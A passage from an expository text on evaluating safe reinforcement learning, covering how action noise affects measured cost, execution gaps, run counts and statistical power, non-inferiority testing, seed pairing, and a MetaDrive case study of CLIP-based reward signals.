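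Switching off the noise changes the reward partly because the simulator clips actions that exceed the allowed range. When a policy's mean action is at full strength and the noise has a variance of 1, the clipped action averages only about 61% of full strength, because clipping removes any noise that would strengthen the action but noise in the opposite direction still weakens it. Without noise, the policy acts at full strength.

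In a simpler task called CostLQR, where the cost is a weighted sum of the squared actions, Gaussian policies had clearly lower costs without noise and then stayed within the limit. The variance was 0.001, the weights add up to 1 and an episode has 50 steps, so noise adds 0.05 to the expected cost, not counting any effect on the state. That is a quarter of the 0.2 limit used in one of the experiments. In a small grid world, however, switching to deterministic actions made almost no difference.

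Montenegro and colleagues also prove a bound on these changes. For both reward and cost,

|value without noise − value with noise| ≤ Lσ√d,

where d is the number of action dimensions and L limits how fast the total reward or cost can change as the actions change. L can grow with the length of the episode. The bound applies to the weight-noise version too, with d as the number of weights. Halving σ halves the largest possible gap.

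The proof assumes that a small change in the actions can't cause a sudden jump in expected cost. This suits CostSwimmer, where a slightly excessive action has a slight cost, but not a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a boundary, as in the earlier example. If the mean action lies just inside such a boundary, even a tiny amount of noise gives a cost near 500, while the deterministic policy has a cost of zero.

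The experiment can also separate the two effects of noise. Comparing one set of trained policies with and without noise shows its effect in testing. Comparing the deterministic versions of policies trained at different noise levels shows its effect on learning, because these tests have no noise. In the second comparison, an intermediate noise level gave the best deterministic policy within the cost limit. Too much noise in the weights hindered learning. Too little can also be a problem, because the algorithm estimates its updates from the effects of random variation. The bound on the variance of those estimates is proportional to 1/σ², so reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100 times as large.

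Five runs per setting are few for finding the best noise level, because that comparison is between policies from separate training runs. They are better suited to measuring the effect of switching off the noise, because each run can be compared with itself. Suppose that five runs have costs of 40, 46, 52, 58 and 64 with noise and 33, 38, 44, 50 and 55 without it. The 95% t intervals for the two means, 40 to 64 and 33 to 55, overlap heavily. But the cost fell by 7 to 9 points in every run, and the 95% interval for the average reduction is 7.1 to 8.9. Reporting only the two separate intervals would wrongly make the effect look uncertain.

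### The execution gap

In CostLQR the deterministic policy was safer than the sampled one. The reverse can happen when a constraint requires a precise result at the end of an episode. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) studies such a case in a simulated hybrid truck, whose battery must finish each trip between 54.8% and 55.2% charged. Its algorithm samples actions during training, but the finished policy acts deterministically in testing.

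They prove a theorem about the gap between the two. Define the violation as the distance of the final charge from the permitted band, or zero if it is inside. Then

violation with mean actions ≤ average violation with sampled actions + ½CV,

where V is the total variance of the action noise over the trip, and C limits the curvature of the relationship between the actions and the final charge. If that relationship is a straight line, C is zero, and the mean actions can't do worse than the sampled actions do on average. If it is curved, random variations don't cancel out. The average result of the sampled actions then differs from the result of the average action, by up to ½CV.

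For example, suppose uneven power use wastes charge, so that each step loses 0.1 percentage points times the square of its noise. With 1,000 steps and a noise variance of 0.01, the loss averages 1.0 point, with a standard deviation of only 0.045. A policy that has learned to compensate for this loss will finish almost every sampled trip very close to 55%. Without noise there is no loss to compensate for, so the same policy finishes at 56%, 0.8 points outside the band, and no number of sampled test trips would have revealed this. The theorem allows a violation of up to 1.0 here.

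The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it shows that a policy can pass a sampled test and fail a deterministic one, but not that any particular policy will. It also treats the mean actions as a fixed sequence with noise added. A real policy reacts to the state, so noise early in the trip changes the later mean actions. The theorem also fixes the decisions to switch the engine on or off, although the policy makes them.

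The experiments compare the new algorithm with a version of PPO-Lagrangian, using ten runs of each. Each policy can follow different priorities among six costs, such as fuel use and emissions, and the researchers tested it with 32 sets of priorities. Over the last 50 updates of training, 99.7% of sampled trips met the charge constraint with the new algorithm and 99.9% with PPO-Lagrangian, but the deterministic tests gave very different results.

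| Drive cycle | Used in training | New algorithm, tests passed out of 32 | PPO-Lagrangian, tests passed out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHDDT | yes | 23.2 | 15.9 |
| FDDR-1 | yes | 31.7 | 27.9 |
| HWFET | yes | 31.9 | 25.0 |
| FDDR-2 | yes | 31.6 | 30.6 |
| PDMHC | no | 28.5 | 28.1 |
| FDDR-3 | no | 26.7 | 5.1 |

The biggest difference, on FDDR-3, is not the best evidence for an execution gap because neither algorithm trained on that cycle. PPO-Lagrangian's failures there could come from the new route, the missing noise or both. A test with sampled actions on FDDR-3 would separate these explanations. The PPO-Lagrangian tests that ended outside the band also missed it by a small amount, with a median of 0.30 percentage points.

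HWFET provides stronger evidence because both algorithms trained on it. In two of the ten PPO-Lagrangian runs, 26 and 30 of the 32 deterministic tests finished between 0.7 and 8.2 points below the band, although more than 99.7% of sampled trips on that cycle had met the constraint. These two runs account for 56 of PPO-Lagrangian's 70 failed tests on HWFET, so most of its runs did well there. Every run of the new algorithm passed at least 28 tests on this cycle. If two of the 20 runs were bound to fail this badly, both would land in the same group of ten 47% of the time by chance. The result shows that a large execution gap can occur, but it is weak evidence that PPO-Lagrangian is more prone to it.

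### SafeExplorer with different amounts of action noise

Noise during training can also cause accidents directly. Daneshmand and colleagues retrained SafeExplorer with three levels of action noise and ten seeds at each level. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of falls during training, with a 95% t interval for each mean.

| Action noise | Falls | 95% interval for the mean |
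|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 ± 211 | 13 to 315 |
| 0.05 | 182 ± 267 | −9 to 373 |
| 0.10 | 388 ± 329 | 153 to 623 |

The spreads are too large to establish that a noise level of 0.05 is harmless or that 0.10 more than doubles the number of falls, although the means suggest both. The table below compares the levels in pairs, using t-tests that allow for unequal variances.

| Comparison | Difference in mean falls | 95% interval | p-value |
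|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.05 | 18 | −209 to 245 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 206 | −76 to 488 | 0.14 |
| 0 and 0.10 | 224 | −39 to 487 | 0.09 |

Between noise levels of 0 and 0.05, the data are compatible with 245 extra falls, which would be well over double the original number, and also with a large reduction. The small difference in means is therefore not evidence that the method tolerates this much noise. Noise makes balancing harder, so an increase in falls at 0.10 is more likely than not, but these runs don't establish it. Including the middle group hardly helps, since a straight line fitted to all 30 runs gives a p-value of about 0.08.

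The t-tests are only approximate because the falls must be spread very unevenly across runs. In the first two rows the standard deviation is greater than the mean, as in OmniSafe's results for PPOLag. For example, nine runs with about 97 falls each and one with about 765 would give 164 ± 211. One more or one fewer run with about 765 falls would change the mean by about 67, far more than the difference between noise levels 0 and 0.05. A list of the 30 individual results would show whether noise makes every run somewhat worse or makes disastrous runs more common.

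Even a clear increase in falls would not establish the cause. The falls happened during training, while the noise was active, so the noise may have caused falls under an otherwise sound policy, or it may have led the algorithm to learn a worse policy. Testing the finished policies without noise would help distinguish these explanations.

The runs without noise are also the only suitable baseline for this table. SafeExplorer's main results average 15, 866 and 830 falls for its three robots. None of these is close to 164, so the settings evidently differed. Comparing the 388 falls at the highest noise level with those results could suggest that noise multiplies falls by 25 or halves them, depending on the robot.

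### Whether to test the sampled policy or the mean action

The main argument for sampling actions in tests is that the constraint applies to the sampled policy. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), for instance, applies the limit to the average cost of episodes that the policy generates. For a Gaussian policy, those episodes include the noise. An algorithm that estimates cost from sampled episodes also uses them to adjust its multiplier, so a test with sampled actions shows whether the policy meets the limit it was trained to meet.

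Randomness can also be part of the best solution. Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode, between a safe option with no reward or cost and a risky option with a reward of 100 and a cost of 50. If the limit on average cost is 25, the best policy takes each option half the time and has an average reward of 50. A deterministic policy must either get no reward or break the limit. Testing only the more likely option would therefore be a very poor measure of how a policy like this performs.

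The argument for testing the mean action is that people will often use it in practice. Montenegro and colleagues point out that real applications often require deterministic behaviour for reliability, safety and traceability. An engineer who plans to switch off the noise needs to know the cost without it, and testing with sampled actions can overestimate or underestimate that cost, as CostLQR and the hybrid truck show. Deterministic tests also often need fewer episodes because they remove one source of within-run variance, although random layouts and start states still cause some.

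Tests of a policy intended for deployment should select actions the same way the policy will in use. A study of whether an algorithm can satisfy its training constraint should use sampled actions. A general benchmark can easily report results both with and without action noise. It should give the average change per run along with the two means, because the change usually has a much narrower confidence interval.

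### When a change in noise looks like a better algorithm

A comparison that tests one algorithm with sampled actions and another with mean actions is invalid, because it measures different quantities. If both algorithms learn the policy in the first row of the boundary example, the one tested with sampled actions will have a cost of about 23 and the one tested with mean actions will have a cost of zero. With ten runs and the variation between runs described there, the 95% interval for the first would be roughly 15 to 31, so the difference would look convincing. More runs would narrow the interval but not remove the error.

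An error of this kind is especially damaging for cost because cost has a fixed limit. Liu and colleagues point out that a constant bias in estimated reward doesn't change which policy has the highest reward, but the same bias in cost can change whether a policy is judged safe. Testing every algorithm the same way makes the comparison consistent, but the results show whether each one meets the limit only under that kind of test.

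Researchers can mix results from sampled and mean actions without noticing if some of their figures come from training records and others from separate tests. Daneshmand and colleagues, for example, calculated final reward from the last tenth of training, when their Gaussian policy was still sampling its actions, whereas Tetteh and Fleming tested mean actions in separate episodes. Either approach is reasonable, but a table that combined figures from both would be misleading. This difference might also explain part of the gap between the two sets of CRAX results on Reacher Reach, if the separate evaluation episodes there used mean actions.

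Using the same kind of test for every algorithm isn't enough if the algorithms finish training with different noise levels. Suppose a new method changes how the multiplier works and, as a side effect, finishes with σ = 0.10 where the old method finishes with 0.11. If both have a mean action 0.2 inside the boundary, the sampled cost falls from 34.5 to 22.8, and the result changes from unsafe to safe. The improvement is real for anyone who uses the sampled policies, but the new multiplier rule may not be needed to get it. Reducing the old method's noise to 0.10 would have lowered the cost by the same amount.

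Researchers can check for this without further training by testing both sets of policies at the same noise level. If the old policies also have a cost of about 23 at σ = 0.10, the difference in noise explains the improvement. If a gap remains, the mean actions must differ as well.

Even then, noise during training might explain the new method's advantage. In the CRAX experiments, a larger bonus for random exploration more than doubled the reward of three algorithms on Point Push. A new method that happened to explore more could have appeared far better there for that reason alone. To rule this out, researchers would have to retrain the old method with the new method's noise settings, using new runs and the same amount of tuning for both.

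## How many runs it takes to detect a real gain

Even a fair comparison, with matched noise settings for both methods, can miss a real improvement if it has too few runs. For example, a new method might lower the true mean cost from 30 to 20, with a standard deviation between runs of 10 for both methods. With five runs of each, the 95% t interval for the difference has a half-width of about 15 points. A study that measured the true reduction of 10 would report an interval from about −5 to 25, which includes zero.

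This study's power, its probability of detecting the reduction, is only 29%. About seven in ten such studies would show no significant difference, even though the new method lowers the cost from above the usual limit of 25 to below it.

Five seeds also seem to have been too few in *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026). On one noisy task, a test with five seeds per method found no significant difference between a new method and its baselines. With fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from every baseline, with each p-value below 0.002. Retesting after a null result raises the risk of a false positive, but these p-values are too small for that to matter much. The researchers then estimated the power of the original test by drawing simulated experiments from the five observed results, with the baseline's results multiplied by 1.5. The test detected this difference 33% of the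 time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. The real power with five seeds may have been lower, because resampling five values tends to understate the spread.

### The sample-size formula

Researchers can work out in advance how many runs they need. Let σ be the standard deviation of run averages, assumed equal for both methods, and let n be the number of runs per method. Each method's mean has a variance of σ²/n, so the difference between two independent means has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

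A two-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. This threshold is z_α, where α is the probability of a false positive, a significant result when the methods don't differ. If the true difference is Δ, the measured differences are spread around Δ in a normal distribution, and 80% of them lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below Δ. This distance is z_β, where β is the probability of missing the difference, here 20%. For a power of 80%, that point must coincide with the threshold, so

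Δ = (z_α + z_β) × σ√(2/n), and therefore

n = 2(z_α + z_β)²σ²/Δ².

With these values, n is about 15.7σ²/Δ², so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The true gain must be at least 2.8 standard errors, and the half-width of the confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors, so the half-width can be at most 70% of the gain. If the half-width equals the gain, the study will miss the gain half the time.

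In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the formula to language models trained further with reinforcement learning. In Verma's experiments, the standard deviation between seeds was about five percentage points.

| True gain | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 99 |

The arithmetic also applies to simulated robots because it depends only on the ratio of σ to Δ. A caption in the book describes a five-point gain as defensible with three runs, but the correct number is 16, as shown in the accompanying table. In *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated t-tests with three observations per group and a true difference of one standard deviation had a power of only 16%.

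Verma also warns that σ must be the spread between independent training runs, not the variation between checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from a limited set of test questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) likewise notes that 200 test questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the same formula but arrives at nine runs for a two-point gain, compared with Verma's 99, because its σ is 1.5 points. However, those nine runs all test the same agent, so they leave out differences between training runs.

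In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), the printed intervals reflect only the choice of test problems. Adding the variance between two control runs put the smallest detectable effect near 0.03. Including this variance is better than ignoring it, but two runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from less than half the estimate to more than 30 times as large.

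### A ten-point reduction in cost

OmniSafe reports standard deviations of 5.64 for TRPOLag and 32.06 for PPOLag on SafetyCarGoal1. If these figures measure variation between runs, detecting a ten-point reduction in cost would take many more runs for PPOLag than for TRPOLag.

| Methods in the comparison | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| Both have a standard deviation of 5.64 | 5 |
| One has 5.64 and the other 32.06 | 84 |
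| Both have 32.06 | 162 |
| Both have 32.06 across single episodes, with no differences between runs and ten episodes per run | 17 |

When two methods have unequal spreads, the formula uses σ₁² + σ₂² in place of 2σ², and giving each method the same number of runs is wasteful. Seventeen runs of the less variable method and 95 of the more variable one would give the same power as 84 of each, with 112 runs in total instead of 168. The last row shows how much the result depends on what the "±" in the table covers.

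The figure of five runs is slightly too low because the formula treats σ as known. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer correct for this with the t distribution. With five runs per method, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 2.306 standard errors, and the power is about 69%. It takes seven runs to get above 80%. For the 162 runs in the third row, the correction adds only about one run.

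Colas and colleagues demonstrate the calculation on HalfCheetah with two versions of the algorithm DDPG, one that explores by adding noise to its actions and one that adds noise to its network's parameters. Five runs of each gave mean rewards of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A t-test that allows for unequal variances gave p = 0.10. Assuming the true gap was the measured 1,382, they calculated that they would fail to detect it 51% of the time with five runs of each version and 19% of the time with ten. When they did ten runs of each, the difference was significant.

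Those miss rates are for a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in a direction chosen beforehand. For the more common two-sided test, the same method gives miss rates of about 68% with five runs and 31% with ten, and the study would need 13 runs of each version.

### When the assumptions fail

The largest error in these calculations usually comes from the estimate of σ. In an example from Colas and colleagues, detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations takes 17 runs per method, but if a pilot study underestimates σ by 40%, the calculation gives seven. A study with seven runs per method would detect the difference only about half the time. For normally distributed scores, about one in six pilots with five runs underestimates σ by 40% or more.

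OmniSafe's standard deviation of 5.64 is just as uncertain if it comes from five runs. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 3.4 to 16.2, so the number of runs needed to detect a ten-point reduction could be anywhere from two to 42. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in a pilot, and then more runs than the formula gives. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten. With a ten-run pilot, the number of runs actually needed could be 3.3 times the estimate, and with 20 runs about 2.1 times.

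The false-positive rate can also differ from the nominal 5%. Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and tested for a difference, so any significant result was a false positive. With small groups, a test based on bootstrap intervals gave false positives about 10% of the time. The t-test gave them slightly more than 5% of the time, perhaps because the scores seemed to have two peaks. In another experiment, comparing two groups of five runs from the same program gave p = 0.031. Colas and colleagues advise using the t-test with a significance level below 5%, and not using the bootstrap test with fewer than 20 runs.

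Rank-based tests, such as the Mann-Whitney test in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, don't assume normally distributed results. But with three runs per method, a two-sided test can't reach significance at the 5% level, even if every run of the new method beats every run of the old one. Six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

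### Reading two intervals

The difference between two methods can be significant even when their 95% intervals overlap. Readers often assume it can't be, which *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists among common errors. When both means have the same standard error and there are many runs, each interval extends 1.96 standard errors from its mean, so the intervals overlap unless the means are at least 3.92 standard errors apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one mean, so the difference is significant once the gap exceeds 1.96 × √2, or about 2.77, standard errors. Gaps between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors are therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

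For example, mean costs of 30 and 20 with standard errors of 3 have confidence intervals of 24.1 to 35.9 and 14.1 to 25.9, which overlap. The interval for the difference is 1.7 to 18.3, which excludes zero. The overlap rule is even more conservative with few runs. With three runs per method, the t intervals overlap until the means differ by 8.6 standard errors, but a difference of 3.9 is significant in a t-test.

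Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, found that p is about 0.01 when two 95% intervals just touch, and that they can overlap by about half the length of one arm before p reaches 0.05. In simulations for *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to matching a 5% test. Error bars of one standard error are too lenient, because they separate once the means are two standard errors apart, where p is about 0.16. The simplest remedy is to report the interval for the difference itself.

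An interval that includes zero doesn't show that there is no effect, either. The interval for the difference in cost between PPOLag and TRPOLag, from about −34 to 45, is compatible with a large advantage for either algorithm. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026) compared an algorithm that has to discover a hidden rule of its environment with one that knows the rule from the start. Over 50 shared seeds, the differences in final reward were −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) on a task with rewards near 84, and −0.1 (−0.4 to 0.2) on another with rewards near 64. These intervals also include zero, but they are narrow enough to show that the two algorithms finish within one point of each other.

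### Why small studies overstate the gains they find

In the opening example, the true reduction in cost is 10 and the standard deviation is also 10. With five runs per method, the measured reduction must exceed about 14.6 to be significant. A significant result will therefore overestimate the improvement by nearly half or more, unless the spread across the sampled runs happens to be smaller than the true spread.

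Significant estimates are therefore not representative of all estimates, as *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* points out. In the simulations in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, significant results averaged 1.4 times the true difference when power was 46%. They averaged 1.8 times the true difference when power was 22%, which corresponds to four runs per method and a true difference of one standard deviation. This upward bias comes from selecting significant results, so it would disappear if researchers published every comparison.

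An inflated gain also leads to follow-up studies that are too small. If the true gain is one standard deviation and the published one is 1.8, a researcher who relies on the published figure will plan about six runs per method instead of 17. The follow-up then has a power of about 35%, so it will probably fail to detect the gain, and that failure may look like evidence that the gain was never real. *Why and how we should join the shift from significance testing* describes this as a general problem, in which actual power is usually lower than planned power because researchers plan around effects that are too large.

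### Higher reward without higher cost

A new safe reinforcement learning method usually has to earn more reward without raising the cost, and a study has less power to show both than to show either one alone. If each test has 80% power and their errors are independent, both succeed 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 89% power for each test, which takes roughly a third more runs.

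The errors may well not be independent. If riskier runs earn more reward and incur more cost, a sample with unusually high reward tends to have unusually high cost too, and the joint power can fall as low as 60%. It is at most 80%, when both tests always succeed or fail together.

Looking for a gain on any of several tasks increases the risk of a false positive, though requiring both results does not. The standard Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, which for eight tasks raises the number of runs needed on each by about 63%.

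A non-significant difference in cost doesn't show that the new method's cost is no higher, because any study can get that result by using too few runs. The mistake is common in other fields. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports on equivalence, 59 of which claimed equivalence after a test had merely failed to find a difference.

Medical researchers use non-inferiority tests for this purpose. They choose a margin M, the largest increase they would accept, and then test the following hypotheses, written here for cost:

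null hypothesis: mean cost of new method − mean cost of old method ≥ M

alternative: mean cost of new method − mean cost of old method < M.

The null hypothesis is that the new method is unacceptably worse, so having too few runs now makes the method less likely to pass. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes the usual procedure. The evaluator computes a two-sided 90% confidence interval for the difference in cost, and the new method passes if the upper end is below M. A method whose cost is higher by exactly M then has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. With a 95% interval the chance would be 2.5%, as simulations in *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* confirm.

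With ten runs per method and a margin of five points, a new method whose measured cost is one point lower can pass or fail depending on the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 5.64, the 90% interval for the difference in cost runs from −5.4 to 3.4, and the method passes because the upper end is below five. If it is 32.06, the interval runs from about −26 to 24, and the method fails. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case.

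To plan such a study, researchers replace Δ in the sample-size formula with the distance between the margin and the true difference. They use 1.645 for z_α because the test is one-sided. The table gives the runs needed per method for a five-point margin and 80% power, before any small-sample correction.

| True difference in cost | Standard deviation 5.64 | Standard deviation 32.06 |
|---|---|---|
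| New method 5 points lower | 4 | 128 |
| No difference | 16 | 509 |
| New method 2 points higher | 44 | 1,413 |

*Equivalence and noninferiority trials* requires researchers to specify and justify the margin before the study. If they choose it after seeing the interval, they can make almost any method pass. A series of new methods, each up to five points worse than the last, could also all pass while the cost keeps rising.

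A method that passes may still exceed the cost limit, since the old method may already exceed it. Showing that the new method meets the limit requires a separate check that the upper end of its own interval is below 25. With a standard deviation of 5.64 and a true mean cost of 22, this takes about 22 runs. If a Lagrangian method holds its true cost at exactly 25, no number of runs will show that it is below 25. The tasks also need enough hazards to reveal a difference, because every method would pass on a task where every policy has almost no cost.

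### Narrowing the interval for the difference

Adding runs reduces the uncertainty caused by random variation, but halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many runs. In CRAX, where the typical standard deviation was about 17.7% of the mean, confirming a lead of 8% would take 77 runs of each algorithm, and a lead of 1% would take about 4,900. More runs don't correct an unfair comparison, such as one between a tuned method and an untuned one.

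Reducing the spread between seeds can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that models stored in a compressed four-bit format had about a third of the usual standard deviation between seeds. Because the number of runs needed depends on σ², one comparison needed about seven runs instead of 56. However, results from compressed models may not hold for ordinary ones, so this only helps if the compressed models are of interest or the two are known to behave alike.

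Extra evaluation episodes help only while W/m, the within-run part of the variance, is large compared with B. In the reacher task, going from one episode to ten cuts the number of runs needed by 75%, but further episodes reduce it much less.

More episodes often help when severe costs are rare. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* says that the number of tail samples per run matters for tail statistics, not the number of runs. That is true of rare bad episodes, but if training occasionally produces a bad policy, only more runs will reveal it.

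Averaging over several tasks also narrows the confidence interval. If a method improves K equally noisy tasks by the same amount, detecting the gain takes only 1/K as many runs per task as it would with one task. If the method improves only one of them, the average gain shrinks by a factor of K while the noise shrinks only by √K, so detecting the gain takes K times as many runs per task as it would with that task alone. A noisy task can also hide a gain on a less noisy one. The average of two tasks with standard deviations of 5.64 and 32.06 has a standard deviation of about 16.3, nearly three times that of the less noisy task.

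Claims about new tasks also need more runs. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, estimating the difference between the two networks to within five points takes 21 paired seeds if the claim covers only the 64 test maps, but 178 if it covers maps in general.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can also train both methods with the same seeds and analyse the difference for each seed. If a seed that is lucky for one method is also lucky for the other, the luck cancels. With a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the variance of the mean difference is

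2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

so the number of runs needed is 1 − ρ times what it would be without pairing. For a ten-point reduction with a standard deviation of 32.06, that means 81 runs per method instead of 162 if ρ is 0.5, and 17 if ρ is 0.9. A negative correlation makes things worse: with ρ = −0.2, the study needs 194.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this on a simulated economy in which a government learns to set taxes for 100 households. One version of the government could also pay a universal basic income. Over 22 shared seeds, the two versions' results had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. When the government's objective combined growth with equality, the basic income reduced the Gini coefficient of wealth, an index of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval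 of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero, so the effect would have been missed.

The two versions were nearly identical, which probably explains the high correlations. Sharma suggests that each seed led the government towards one of a few kinds of tax policy, whether or not it could pay a basic income. Pairing should work less well if the methods use their random numbers for different purposes, or if much of the randomness doesn't come from the seed.

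Reveron-Fonseca's two networks, for example, shared 30 seeds, and their success rates had standard deviations of 8.7 and 8.2 points. If the runs were independent, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is almost exactly what the interval for the paired difference implies. The correlation between paired runs must have been close to zero, so pairing did not narrow the interval.

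With few runs, pairing uncorrelated scores widens the confidence interval on average. Five pairs provide only five differences for estimating the spread, so the t multiplier rises from 2.306 to 2.776. The correlation has to be about 0.3 before pairing narrows the interval on average, and with three pairs it has to exceed 0.5. A permutation test, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses for paired seeds, compares the observed total difference with the totals from every possible assignment of signs. It doesn't need normally distributed scores, but it assumes that the differences are symmetric around zero if the methods are equally good. Five pairs have only 32 sign assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, and significance at the 5% level requires at least six pairs.

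Correlations are likely to be low in deep reinforcement learning. In the robot-control experiments described earlier, even two runs of the same algorithm from the same initial weights had almost uncorrelated scores. A pilot study can estimate ρ. Unless ρ is clearly positive, a plan that relies on pairing will have too few runs.

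## MetaDrive: a 12-point safety gain set against repeated training

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained two driving algorithms with the same ten seeds and found that one had far fewer severe failures. They also trained the better one a second time with the same settings. This repeat, which few studies include, directly measures how much such a result can vary by chance.

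The baseline is PPO-Lagrangian. The new method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds signals from CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a written description. During training, CLIP compares pictures of the scene with four descriptions of good driving and four of dangerous driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". The match with good driving adds a bonus to the agent's reward, scaled by a confidence weight between 0 and 1. The average match with dangerous driving helps update the multiplier λ and could in principle give early warning of collisions. The policy never receives the pictures.

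The danger signal had almost no effect. When Tetteh and Fleming recomputed the multiplier updates without it, λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run. The confidence weight also filtered little, with median values between 0.90 and 0.98 in videos from the hardest setting. In practice, the new method there is PPO-Lagrangian with an extra reward of up to about 0.06 per step.

### Four comparisons

MetaDrive is a simulator that generates roads and traffic. Its Easy, Medium and Hard settings have three, five and seven blocks of road, with denser traffic at each level. Tetteh and Fleming trained each method for a million steps per run, with three seeds on Easy, five on Medium and ten on Hard. They tested every policy over 50 episodes, using its mean actions. The cost limit was 25, and an episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100.

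They also used a task from Bullet Safety-Gym, in which a car must reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box. Each method had six runs there, three of one million steps and three of two million, with 200 test episodes per run.

| Setting | Runs per method | Catastrophe rate, baseline | Catastrophe rate, with CLIP | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +18.7 | +5.3 to +35.3 |
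| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | +2.0 | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −12.2 | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −0.5 | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole runs, so they include the differences between trainings.

Medium and Bullet both show no detectable change, but they support very different conclusions. On Medium, the interval is compatible with CLIP preventing a third of the catastrophes or increasing them by more than half. On Bullet, it nearly excludes a change of more than three points in either direction. A t interval, which better accounts for having only six runs, is slightly wider, at −3.7 to 2.7. But three points is almost a quarter of the baseline rate, so a modest relative benefit remains possible.

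Bullet's interval is narrow because its twelve policies have similar catastrophe rates, from 8.5% to 16%. Testing each policy on 200 random episodes would produce about that much spread even if all twelve were equally safe. On Medium, the rates range from 6% to 40%.

### Why three runs can't settle the result on Easy

The bootstrap interval for Easy excludes zero, but it is too narrow because it comes from only three runs per method. A t interval for the same runs includes zero, going from about −16 to 53, so the runs are weak evidence that CLIP makes driving more dangerous there.

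An exact permutation test works without estimating a spread from three values. It pools the six results, divides them into two groups of three in every possible way, and counts the divisions where the difference between groups is at least as large as the observed one. If the method does not affect the distribution of results, every division is equally likely. *AdaStop* (2023) explains that this controls the false-positive rate at any fixed sample size.

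With three runs per method there are only 20 ways to divide the runs between the methods, so the one-sided p-value can't be below 1/20, or 0.05, and the two-sided p-value can't be below 0.10, as with the Mann-Whitney test. On Easy, the baseline runs had catastrophe rates of 10%, 12% and 20%, and the CLIP runs had rates of 20%, 28% and 50%. Because of the tie at 20%, one other division is as extreme as the observed one in the same direction, so the p-value is 0.10 one-sided and 0.20 two-sided.

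Tetteh and Fleming therefore call the Easy result adverse but don't claim significance. That seems right, because a test that could not have reached significance doesn't show that the method is harmless, and a rise of 19 points would be serious if it held up with more runs.

### Nine of ten seeds improved on Hard

With ten runs per method, Hard allows stronger tests. The table shows the catastrophe rates for each shared seed.

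| Seed | Baseline | With CLIP | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 26% | 24% | −2 |
| 123 | 22% | 10% | −12 |
| 456 | 60% | 18% | −42 |
| 789 | 14% | 40% | +26 |
| 1337 | 34% | 12% | −22 |
| 2024 | 44% | 24% | −20 |
| 2718 | 24% | 20% | −4 |
| 3141 | 26% | 20% | −6 |
| 4242 | 34% | 20% | −14 |
| 5555 | 32% | 6% | −26 |

A sign test uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, the probability that at least nine of ten seeds would change in the same direction is 2 × (1 + 10)/2¹⁰, or 0.021, so by this test the improvement is unlikely to be luck.

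The result is rather fragile, however. Seed 42 counts as an improvement because the CLIP policy had 12 catastrophes in 50 episodes and the baseline had 13. One more catastrophe under the CLIP policy would have made this seed a tie. *Probe with Participation Trophies* leaves ties out of the sign test, so eight of the nine remaining seeds would have been improvements, giving p = 0.04. With two more catastrophes, the CLIP policy would have done worse than the baseline on this seed, and eight improvements out of ten would have given p = 0.11.

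Other reasonable tests of the same ten seeds give the following results.

| Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Sign test on catastrophe rates | 0.02 |
| t-test treating the two sets of runs as independent | 0.03 |
| Paired t-test | 0.06 |
| Exact permutation test on the signs of the paired changes | 0.07 |
| Sign test on the share of episodes over the limit of 25 | 0.11 |
| Sign test on mean cost | 0.34 |

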